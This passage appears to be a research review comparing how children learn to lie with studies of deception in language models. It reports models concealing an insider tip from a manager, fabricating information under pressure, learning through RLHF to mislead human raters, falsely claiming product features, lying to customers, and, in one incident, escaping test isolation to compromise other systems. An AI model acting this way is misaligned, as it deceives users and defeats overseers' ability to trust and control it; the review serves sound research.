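A Dutch study of 5,263 adolescents has the same limitation but a more representative sample. In *Developmental Trajectories and Predictors of Lying in Adolescence*, mothers reported on their children's lying at 10, 14 and 18. Most of the adolescents (84.4 percent) lied rarely throughout, and another 13.6 percent lied more often, though slightly less as they got older. Unlike the teachers in Quebec, the Dutch mothers did not describe a group whose lying increased. This may be because the Dutch study did not select children for disruptive behaviour, or because mothers see less of what teenagers do at school.

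Boys were more likely to be in the group that lied more often, as were adolescents from poorer families and those whose parents supervised them less, disciplined them inconsistently or hit them. The link with hitting agrees with other evidence on harsh punishment, but lying may also lead parents to punish more, as the Singapore results suggest.

Asking people about their own lies gives different results, because they can count the lies that nobody noticed. The British Psychological Society's *How do lying skill and frequency change through life* (2015) describes a study by Evelyne Debey and colleagues of 1,005 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 77. Participants reported telling an average of two lies in the past 24 hours. Teenagers reported the most, 2.8, and the youngest children and oldest adults reported the fewest.

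This seems to conflict with reports from parents and teachers that lying stays low or falls, probably in part because teenagers hide their lies better. Six-year-olds may also forget their lies or not think of them as lies, which would make the rise to adolescence look steeper. Since Debey's team tested each person only once, the differences between ages may partly be differences between generations.

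The average is also a poor guide to how often most people lie. Half of the participants reported no lies, and 9 percent told more than half of the total. With an average of two lies per person, about 90 people must have told more than a thousand, or over 11 each, while the other 915 averaged about one. A few teenagers who lie a lot could therefore raise the average for their age group even if the typical teenager lies no more than before.

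Debey's team measured skill at lying separately. Participants answered questions such as "Can pigs fly?" as fast as they could, truthfully or falsely depending on the colour of the answer options. Young adults of 18 to 29 were the fastest and made the fewest mistakes. Performance improved through childhood and declined after young adulthood, until people over 60 did about as well as children of six to eight. So people lie most skilfully at about the age when they report starting to lie less.

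Skill here means only saying something false quickly. Nobody believes that pigs can fly, and the participant isn't trying to persuade anyone, so the task resembles the game in which children say "bird" while looking at a fish. The researchers had expected skill to depend on inhibitory control, but it was only weakly related to performance on their test of stopping a response at a signal. Performance on that test also stayed fairly stable after young adulthood, while skill at answering falsely declined.

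### The few who lie a great deal

Prolific liars are rare even among young people with serious criminal records. In *Pants on fire*, Decrop and Docherty (2024) used interviews with 1,170 male juvenile offenders in the United States, covering ages 14 to 26. They measured what they call atypical lying, which includes lying for fun or for no reason and a general inclination to be dishonest. *Pathways to honesty* reports that 55.3 percent of the offenders stayed low on this measure, 39.3 percent started at a moderate level and declined, and 5.4 percent stayed high. The moderate and high groups were both more likely to have behaviour problems later, even though the moderate group's lying had declined.

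These are the offenders' own answers, so they include lies that no adult detected. But a habitual liar may lie to an interviewer too. Talwar responds to this concern in McGill University's *Pathological lying in teens is associated with executive function deficits, study indicates* (2026), saying that people who report more lying also tend to cheat and lie more in practice.

That release describes a study of more than 500 young people aged 10 to 18, which she conducted with Drew Curtis and Christian Hart. It combined a general sample with a group whose parents thought they were pathological liars, meaning that they lied persistently and often compulsively. The researchers found evidence of pathological lying in 63 participants, who reported an average of 9.6 lies a day, more than three times the teenage average in Debey's study. This doesn't show how common pathological lying is, because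 the study sought out young people suspected of it. The pathological liars did not necessarily have conduct disorder or antisocial traits, so chronic lying can occur without the wider problems seen in Quebec.

They did have clear problems with working memory and impulse control. This looks like the opposite of the pattern in small children, where better executive function went with more lying. *Longitudinal associations between impulsivity and lie‐telling in childhood and adolescence* found a similar reversal among 1,148 young people aged 9 to 15 at the start of the study. Those who were more impulsive reported more lying to parents, friends and teachers a year later.

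The two sets of results are compatible because self-control can affect both a child's ability to lie and their decision to do so. By 13, nearly everyone has enough self-control to hold back the truth, and it matters more for resisting a lie that would solve a problem now but cause a worse one later.

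## Tests of deception in trained language models

Psychologists test false-belief understanding with short stories and questions, so researchers could give the same tests to language models almost unchanged. Since the first results, researchers have disagreed about whether passing means the same thing for a model as for a child.

### False-belief stories

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. A version from 2020 solved about 40 percent, roughly the level of a child of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, the level of a six-year-old.

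Kosinski then made the scoring much stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task consists of a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character is not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. A model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly. A GPT-3 version from November 2022 solved only 20 percent of the tasks, although an older version had solved 70 percent under the old rule. GPT-4, from June 2023, solved 75 percent, which he compared with the performance of six-year-olds in past studies.

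A model's "age" and the size of the jump between models therefore depend a great deal on the scoring. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. It then gets all 16 answers in a task right with probability *p*¹⁶, so a jump from 20 to 75 percent of tasks solved could reflect a rise from 90.4 to 98.2 percent on single questions. Errors probably cluster in the harder stories, so this is only a rough guide.

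The stories in which nobody is mistaken matter because of an objection to Kosinski's first results. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 had correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent. The probability was 98 percent when Sam could not read, 97 percent when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87 percent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

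Three-year-olds who fail Maxi's test name the place where the chocolate really is. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake by attributing a false belief to people who knew the truth. A model could learn this error from training on many stories like Maxi's, since the main character is nearly always wrong.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. His changes did not always mislead the model, however. When the bag was transparent, the model completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate". An earlier version of his paper reported the opposite, apparently because his prompt contained an extra space.

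In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) gave matching tests to 11 models and 73 children in the Netherlands. They also gave the models two rewritten versions of some stories, one with new names and objects and one with an entirely new plot. Most models outscored the seven- and eight-year-olds on first-order false belief. Among the fine-tuned models, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly outscored the children on second-order false belief, and both scored well below the children when the plot was new.

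The children's scores were oddly low, at 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order story and 0.225 on the second-order one. They had to read the story on a screen, type their answer and then explain it, and the explanation counted for two of the three points. Typing is no obstacle for the models, so the comparison favours them. The children's low scores also make GPT-4's failure on the new second-order plot more striking.

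The larger fine-tuned models did much better with stories about white lies, jokes and sarcasm. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets books instead and says she is happy, much like a child in the disappointing-gift task. GPT-4's score was close to perfect and barely changed when the plots were new. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and online forums are full of such exchanges. A model could learn from them how people explain a polite lie without necessarily learning when to tell one.

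The reviews of 2025 and 2026 discuss the same evidence. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most of the work uses false-belief tests and studies GPT models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still contrasts GPT-4's high scores, including above-human scores on irony, with Ullman's transparent-bag results. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes starting with a true-belief story, so that researchers do not mistake a failure to understand the text for a failure to understand beliefs.

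GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a newer model may well answer Ullman's transparent-bag story correctly. But his stories have been public since 2023, so the model may have seen them in training. New plots, like those van Duijn and colleagues wrote, are a better test.

### Fooling a burglar

A model that can predict what a mistaken person will do may still be unable to mislead anyone. Hagendorff (2023) tested ten models for both abilities in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*. In one of his deception tasks, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive object. The prompt gives the model the goal of preventing the theft, and the model has to choose which room to point out. In another task, the model chooses which of two boxes to label as the valuable one.

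In the harder versions, the burglar knows that the model plans to trick him. To deceive him, the model should then tell the truth instead of lying and point to the room that contains the object, because he will go to the other one.

The table shows how often OpenAI's two best models at the time gave the right or successful answer. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task | ChatGPT, rooms | ChatGPT, labels | GPT-4, rooms | GPT-4, labels |
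|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict where a misled person will look | 99% | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| Predict where a forewarned person will look | 86% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Fool an unsuspecting burglar | 90% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Fool a forewarned burglar | 6% | 3% | 12% | 62% |
| Fool a forewarned burglar, after an instruction to reason step by step | 3% | 4% | 70% | 73% |

ChatGPT scored far below chance against the forewarned burglar, so it kept using the simple trick rather than choosing at random. It acted like a child in the cup game who points to the empty cup even when the opponent is suspicious.

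GPT-4 could say where a forewarned person would look, but it seldom used this to deceive that person when it had to choose a room itself. Such second-order deception became more common when Hagendorff told the model to think step by step about what everyone believed, though it still sometimes lost track of which object was where.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that these tasks supply the deceptive goal. The prompt describes both rooms and what the burglar knows, then gives the model an aim it can achieve only by misleading him. On this view, the results show that a model can work out how to deceive, but not that it has developed a goal of deceiving anyone.

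The objection is correct, and Hagendorff concedes much of it. He deliberately wrote the aims into the tasks because he assumes that models have no intentions of their own, and he says that his study cannot show how inclined models are to deceive. When he left the aim out, ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the misleading option in 17 percent of cases on average, which he takes as a sign of slight misalignment with human values. Error is a simpler explanation, since nobody gains from the wrong answer. GPT-4 directed people to the wrong room in only 0.4 percent of these cases but mislabelled the box in 23 percent, and a general inclination to deceive should not vary so much between the two tasks.

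Experimenters who study children supply goals too. In the cup game, children learn that they win a sticker if the adult guesses wrong. But the experimenter doesn't present misleading the adult as one of two options, and many three-year-olds take days to discover that strategy. Hagendorff's tasks don't test whether a model can make this discovery. They also don't include a situation like the one in the peeking task, where a child has already done something wrong and nobody has suggested hiding it.

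### Questioning after a broken rule

The nearest counterpart to the peeking task is a stock-trading simulation that Scheurer and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Shkolnikov describes it, GPT-4 plays an investment manager under pressure to perform. It receives an insider tip, can trade on it, and later reports the trade to its manager. Nobody tells it to lie. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided mentioning the tip, though how often it traded depended strongly on whether its instructions encouraged profit or discouraged such behaviour.

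Scheurer and colleagues measured deception only in runs where the model had made the trade, just as psychologists calculate the rate of lying only among children who peeked. The same caution applies, because instructions that discourage insider trading leave fewer runs with anything to hide, and those runs may not be typical.

A model's answers also involve chance in a way that a child's do not. The program that runs a model usually picks each next piece of text at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model has given. If a model gives "yes, I had a tip" a probability of 80 percent and a denial 20 percent, it will deny the tip in about one run out of five. Scheurer and colleagues selected text this way. Shkolnikov showed the effect in two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with questions about an equipment log that the models could read. Where the program's settings allowed a false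 answer, about one answer in five was false, even when the model had given the true answer the higher probability. Chance can explain occasional denials, but not denials in nearly every run.

To avoid the problem, Shkolnikov measured the probabilities directly in a version of the trading scenario. He asked whether non-public information had reached the trader before the announcement, and varied what Amy, the manager, already knew. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when Amy didn't know about it than when she did. The four-year-olds in Klafka's research showed a similar sensitivity, lying only to listeners who could be fooled.

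But the sentence about Amy's knowledge also repeats the answer, that someone told the trader about the merger before it was public. A model that has just reread this fact may be more likely to confirm it, whatever Amy knows. Shkolnikov reports that a follow-up on the wording was inconclusive. He could test this explanation by having the text say that a third person, who will never see the report, knows about the tip. If concealment fell by just as much, Amy's knowledge would not be the reason.

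The form of the question also had a large effect. When "no" was the concealing answer, Amy's ignorance raised concealment by 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. When Shkolnikov reversed the question so that "yes" was the concealing answer, the increases were 8 points and 1 point. Toddlers' "yes" and "no" answers have a comparable weakness, and asking the question both ways would be as useful with them as it was here.

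Shkolnikov gave the trader the aim of maximising returns. This increased concealment both when hiding the tip preserved the profit (by 12 points in Gemma) and when it forfeited the profit (by 3 points). Models hiding the tip to protect the profit should have stopped when doing so forfeited it, so the instruction may have suggested a type of person, the unscrupulous trader, more than a goal to pursue. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks on how well the models had registered the payoffs fell below his standard.

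### Keeping up the denial

A child who has denied peeking must remember the denial while answering the next question, but a model has less to remember because its earlier answers remain in the text it is continuing. Shkolnikov asked his two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The models had not made a choice at that point, and when he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Once an answer was in the text, however, the model's later preference matched it in about 99 percent of cases.

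Those were harmless numbers, not lies, but a model that has denied an insider tip may keep denying it because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. This would look like good leakage control without requiring any plan to protect the lie. It would also make the first answer especially important, since the model should stick to an early admission as much as to an early denial.

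A model can also admit a misdeed but conceal part of it. *When Agents Collude* (2026) places several copies of Llama 3.1, a small open model, in a version of the trading scenario after they were trained in a way intended to discourage deception. In one printed example, the models make the illegal trade and the manager asks whether they knew about the merger. They agree that a denial would be dishonest, and each then admits having had confidential information but declines to name the source. The paper contrasts this with "persistent denial", but a single example does not show how often either occurs.

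A model can confess to a hidden act and still mislead the user about why it did it, and researchers have begun to score such partial confessions separately. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), a second model reads the conversation and judges whether the first admitted to doing the hidden act. Blaming others does not count, and neither does an admission in reasoning that the user cannot see. The second model then judges separately whether the answer makes the motive look innocent, as in "I did it by accident".

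*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a follow-up question that directly asks the model whether its last answer contained false statements or left out key facts. A model that stands by its answer because it followed policy counts as not confessing. Refusals to evaluate the answer go into a third category, which avoids the problem in Lewis's first study of toddlers, where silence was counted together with false denials.

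### Pressure and trust over a long task

The trading scenario covers one decision and a few questions, whereas *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models work through 14 connected consulting tasks for a start-up company, with up to three attempts at each. Another model acted as supervisor, commenting on each attempt and keeping a score, from −1 to 1, for how much it trusted the first model. Random events added pressure, from low-level ones, such as losing part of a customer survey, to critical ones, such as losing all of the research. Afterwards, a third model read the complete record and marked the attempts it judged deceptive.

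Across 20 runs for each of 11 models, the share of deceptive attempts ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for DeepSeek V3. The rate was 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 percent for GPT-4o. The models mostly deceived by making up information, but concealment and evasive answers accounted for a larger share when the events left a model without facts it needed.

Xu and colleagues studied pressure more closely in GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1. Deception increased steadily in both models as pressure rose from low to high. At the critical level, GPT-4o's deception rate dropped, and its answers often included a statement about the need to be honest and reliable. This may be because the most alarming events resembled the situations in which developers train models to be careful.

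Models that deceived more also had lower trust scores, and DeepSeek V3's average was below −0.75. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust. This is plausible, but the judgements of deception and trust both come from models reading the same work. A model that does poor work could lose the supervisor's trust and also look deceptive to the auditor, without either causing the other.

The functional definition of deception is also hard to apply here, because it requires a false statement to benefit the model, and in this simulation any answer that the supervisor accepts does so. An invented sales figure would earn the same approval whether it was an attempt to cover up missing data or an ordinary error. The researchers had people check the auditor's judgements, which helps with obvious mistakes but cannot establish whether the model had information that contradicted the figure.

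False claims by a model about its own work are clearer cases. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round of research each citation came from. The model kept failing, then claimed that it had "internalized" the requirement while still citing incorrectly. Xu and colleagues interpret this as an intention to mislead. The model may instead have produced a typical human reply to criticism without checking whether it was true. Either way, a supervisor who believed the claim would stop looking for the mistake.

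Reading the whole record, rather than only the step after each event, turned up 7.1 percent more deceptive cases, including omissions that came several turns later. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so the rates do not describe current systems.

Shkolnikov discusses a more recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working method of breaking into a system. They used tools, exchanged messages stored outside the models, escaped the isolation meant to contain them, and compromised other organisations' systems.

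He regards the incident as strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of deceptive agency. The test supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept the models working on it. Breaking out of a test is also not in itself a false statement or a concealment, just as peeking at a toy is not a lie. A model would be doing the equivalent of lying if it answered falsely when the people in charge asked about the breakout.

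### Does a false answer take effort?

Children take longer to say "bird" when they are looking at a fish, presumably because they have to hold back the true answer. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each word or part of a word whether the statement is true or false, so a one-word lie does not take it noticeably longer. Any comparable effort would have to appear in how the model uses that computation.

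In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told a small version of Llama 3.1 to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers used a method that converts the state of each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. A few formatting markers with no content came before the answer, and at these markers the middle layers were already producing "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

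Finding a word there does not prove that the model needs it, so the researchers also switched off parts of the network. Disabling early and middle layers at the markers made the model much worse at lying and often led it to tell the truth. The same test on truthful answers did not show this dependence on the markers.

The lie also depended on very few components. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, reduced lying to the rate of the model's ordinary mistakes. In another example, the model had described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it correctly called him the founder of Amazon.

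This resembles inhibitory control in that the model seems to produce the true answer by default, and a separate process has to replace it. But the researchers had instructed the model to lie, and the heads may simply carry that instruction to the place where the model forms its answer. A good comparison would be to ask the model to name an Australian city that isn't the capital. It would have to avoid "Canberra" and give an answer such as "Sydney", without lying. If the same heads were necessary for this task, their role would be to suppress an obvious answer, which is closer to what the day–night task measures in children than to deception.

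Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether detectors trained on one kind of lie work on others, as they could if lying had one internal signature. They used six types of detector that read the internal state of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. They measured how often a detector gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over four kinds of lie, this rate was between 0.41 and 0.48 for the six types.

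Scores varied widely around the average. One detector scored 0.84 when the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, such as being human. The same detector scored 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to carry out a dangerous task, which means it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. Detectors trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93. The information needed to detect lies seems to be present, but in a different form for each kind of lie. Differences in topic or wording between the lies and the honest answers may also explain part of the 0.93 average.

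The few heads that Huan and colleagues found may therefore be specific to lies in which the model follows an instruction to give a wrong answer. A detector trained on such lies would then pick up little signal when a model lies for another reason.

### Deception without written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can check this reasoning for plans to deceive, but they may miss simple lies, which models can tell without writing a plan first. Huan and colleagues' model gave false one-word answers with nothing written beforehand, and GPT-4 deceived Hagendorff's unsuspecting burglar without an instruction to reason. Written reasoning helped with the harder task of deceiving a forewarned burglar, where an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4's success in the room task from 12 to 70 percent.

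Shkolnikov compared answers with and without reasoning in the trading scenario. Some versions gave the model a reason to hide the tip, because a report that mentioned it would cost the trader the profit. Others also told the model to credit the trade to public analysis. When the models had to answer at once, adding this instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. So the models could conceal on instruction without writing out any reasoning first, but a motive alone had much less effect than a motive with instructions.

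Reasoning did not close this gap, though it gave the models a chance to work out the tactic from the motive. About 87 percent of the reasoning texts stated the final answer, so Shkolnikov cut each one off before that point and measured the gap again. It was still 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be better at finding the tactic on their own.

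### Generations are not ages

Kosinski and Hagendorff both found that newer models did better than older ones, but these results compare separate models rather than following one model as it develops. GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3 in size, training text and fine-tuning all at once. Comparing them is more like testing two people who grew up in different places with different schooling than testing one child at three and again at five.

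Van Duijn and colleagues came a little closer to studying development by testing models with only pretraining alongside fine-tuned ones. None of the four pretrained-only models reached the children's average over all the tests. Every model that did was both large and fine-tuned, so the effects of size and fine-tuning are hard to separate. Fine-tuning did not always help when size stayed the same. Falcon, a small model, answered some second-order questions correctly with pretraining alone but none after fine-tuning.

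To follow development within one model, researchers would have to test checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during training. They could see whether the model learns to predict how someone with a false belief will act before it learns to mislead people, and whether either ability appears suddenly. Unlike children in longitudinal studies, who may get better at a game through practice, a checkpoint does not change however many times researchers test it.

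## Training experiments that make language models more or less deceptive

Researchers who want to know what makes a model deceptive have to train one and compare it before and after, because testing a finished model leaves it unchanged. What the model can learn about deceiving depends on what the training measures.

### What the two objectives can teach

Added up over a text, the pretraining penalty that the program tries to reduce is:

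*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the piece of text at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it, given all the text before it.

Suppose the text is a story in which a boy breaks a window, tells his father he was at school all day, and then gives himself away by mentioning the glass. A model gets a lower penalty for predicting the false alibi, and also for predicting the slip. From many such passages, it can learn when people lie, what they say and how others catch them. A story in which the boy gets away with it is just as useful for training. But the model learns nothing about the consequences of its own lies at this stage, because nobody acts on its predictions.

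Shkolnikov compares a model that deceives in this way to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may end up believing something false, but whoever wrote the script devised the strategy. He adds that a model can combine and extend the patterns it has learned, so it may use a trick that is new to a task but did not originate in the model. This claim is hard to disprove when the training text contains so many lies, and the same could be said of a child who has heard many stories about liars.

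In reinforcement learning, the program tries to make a different quantity as large as possible:

*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × E[ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))]

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer, and *r* is the reward for that answer. E is the average over many requests and answers. The second term penalizes drifting from the starting model. It compares the probability that the model now gives its answer, π, with the probability that the starting model would have given it, π₀. β sets the weight of this penalty.

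The model's own answers now affect its training, but the formula contains no term for truth, so an answer's truth affects its score only as far as the scorer can detect it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is usually a model of people's preferences, called a reward model.

### Imitation and exploration

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that language models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know, whereas children also discover things by acting on the world. If this holds for lying, a model would reproduce the kinds of lies people have written down, while a child would find out what a lie does by telling one.

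In one study, 42 children aged three to seven had to choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent to help them hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. On problems like this, children picked a workable object in 85 percent of cases and adults in 96 percent. Language models were nearly as good as people at saying which object goes best with a coffee sleeve (the lid), but much worse at choosing one that could replace it.

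Another study used a machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models received the children's observations in words and struggled to draw the right conclusions. This comparison favours the children, who could choose what to try next. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

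*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives one reason to doubt that learning from text is only imitation. Researchers have extracted latent knowledge about materials science from a word-embedding model, a much simpler system that represents words as lists of numbers. Text can therefore yield more than its writers stated. But people interpreted the results, and it is less clear whether a model could recognise on its own that a new solution is better than an old one.

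A stronger reply is that models trained with reinforcement learning learn from consequences, as children do in the cup game. Such a model produces many answers and repeats the ones that score well. It explores less widely than a child, because developers choose the tasks and the scorer, but it could still find a way of misleading the scorer that it never read about.

### What a fallible rater rewards

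Suppose a rater accepts 90 percent of correct answers, 60 percent of convincing wrong ones and 20 percent of plainly wrong ones. Each accepted answer earns the model one point. The table shows two ways the model could improve its score on 100 questions.

| | Correct | Convincing but wrong | Plainly wrong | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 40 | 59 |
| 20 plainly wrong answers become convincing | 50 | 30 | 20 | 67 |
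| 10 plainly wrong answers become correct | 60 | 10 | 30 | 66 |

The reward is slightly higher for the first change, although it doesn't make the model more accurate. The rater, though no less careful, now accepts 44 percent of the wrong answers, up from 28 percent.

The model earns 0.7 points for correcting a plainly wrong answer and 0.4 for making it convincing. It therefore scores more through persuasion whenever it can make more than 1.75 answers convincing for each one it could correct. Correcting a wrong answer that is already convincing adds only 0.3 points.

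The weight of the drift penalty, β, also affects which answers training favors. For a single question, *J* is largest when the probability of each kind of answer is proportional to π₀ × e^(*r*/β). Suppose the starting model answers a hard question correctly 1 percent of the time, convincingly but wrongly 9 percent of the time, and plainly wrongly 90 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, the mixture that maximizes *J* has about 17 percent correct answers, 35 percent convincing wrong ones and 47 percent plainly wrong ones. With β = 0.05, about 98 percent would be correct.

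Training with this rater therefore favors correct answers over persuasive wrong ones when the model can find the correct answer and the penalty is weak enough. If the starting model never gives the correct answer, training cannot reinforce it, and the model can raise its score only by making its wrong answers more convincing.

### Models that convinced people without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, using two small models and human evaluators. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to check the answer and could consult the story. The other model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check.

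The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other on judgements of arguments about stories like these. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval by evaluators | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
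|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers. The reading model's invented evidence became more believable, and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. The programming model's code became harder to read and often passed the tests evaluators wrote even when it was wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs but still made more mistakes.

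Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was at least part of the problem. A detector that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a deliberately deceptive model did little better than chance on the new programs.

But flaws in the training setup may explain much of the reading result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, to less than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model usually had no way to learn the right answer. The reward model was not given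 the story at all and could not recognise a right answer, which made the setup close to the worst case in the rater example.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with one of the two reading rewards, using full stories instead of shortened ones, a newer model, and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They conclude that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slightly fell, but their results do not quite support this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return, so the newer model or the written reasoning must have made a difference too.

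They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The programming result is also less affected, because the code cut off only about a third of the problems, though a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens when a model cannot learn to give correct answers than of what RLHF normally does.

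### A shop assistant that says yes

Missing information cannot explain a later result, because the model had been given the relevant fact. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop where a customer asks for a product with a particular feature. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, is told that it doesn't, or is told nothing either way. The table shows how often a small Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction.

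| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues say that training increased deception most when the truth was unknown, which is correct in percentage points and in odds, but not as a multiple of the rate before training. False claims became about four times as common when the truth was unknown and almost six times as common when the feature was absent.

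They describe the trained model's behaviour with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, speech produced with indifference to the truth. To measure it, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives a statement as its "internal belief". They then calculate

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between these probabilities and what the model claims to the customer. An honest speaker has an *r* near 1, and one who consistently says the opposite of what they believe has an *r* near −1. Both get an index near 0, because what they say depends on what they believe. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to their beliefs gets an index near 1.

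After RLHF, the model's claims matched its multiple-choice answers less closely, and the researchers conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. It still claimed the feature 30 points less often when the feature was absent than when it was present, so it was not completely indifferent to the truth. The multiple-choice probabilities may not deserve to be called beliefs, since they are only the model's answers to a differently worded question.

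RLHF also increased true but misleading statements, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns that leaves out the risk. A scorer that checks only for false statements would miss these. The evidence for this increase is weaker because another model labelled the statements, and people given the same labelling task often disagreed with each other.

### How often a model lies and how well

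*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) distinguishes lying from ignorance by testing what the model knows before giving it a reason to lie. The model plays a customer-service agent and first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, such as a refund to their card. The researchers count lies only in cases where this first answer is correct. There are 112 cases in eight areas, including refunds, rental deposits and debt collection. In 48 of them the company is right to refuse, which checks that the model can tell justified refusals from unjustified ones.

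The same model then deals with a simulated customer under three sets of instructions. One tells it to be accurate. Another gives it a business reason to refuse but doesn't mention lying (incentive-driven deception), and the third tells it to deny what the customer is owed and invent an explanation (instructed deception). The table shows the share of conversations in which six of the 18 models lied to customers who started out suspicious.

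| Model | Incentive only | Instructed to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, the average rate of lying was about 25 percent with an incentive and 69 percent with an instruction to deceive. When the instructions asked only for accuracy, none of the 16 models with reported results lied more than 2.1 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed instructions to deceive about equally often, but only DeepSeek often lied without one, a difference that a test of instructed deception alone would not have shown.

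In the refund cases, the incentive includes an instruction to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation", which an agent could take as permission to lie. A milder version that only mentioned the cost of refunds would better test whether a model starts to deceive on its own.

The preliminary question also covers only what the customer is owed. An agent might admit that a refund is available but invent a fee, and the researchers had not checked what it knew about fees. If lies are left out from every conversation in which the agent mentioned the correct option, the average lying rate for 15 models falls from 22 to 15 percent with an incentive and from 63 to 52 percent with an instruction, so the gap between the two conditions remains.

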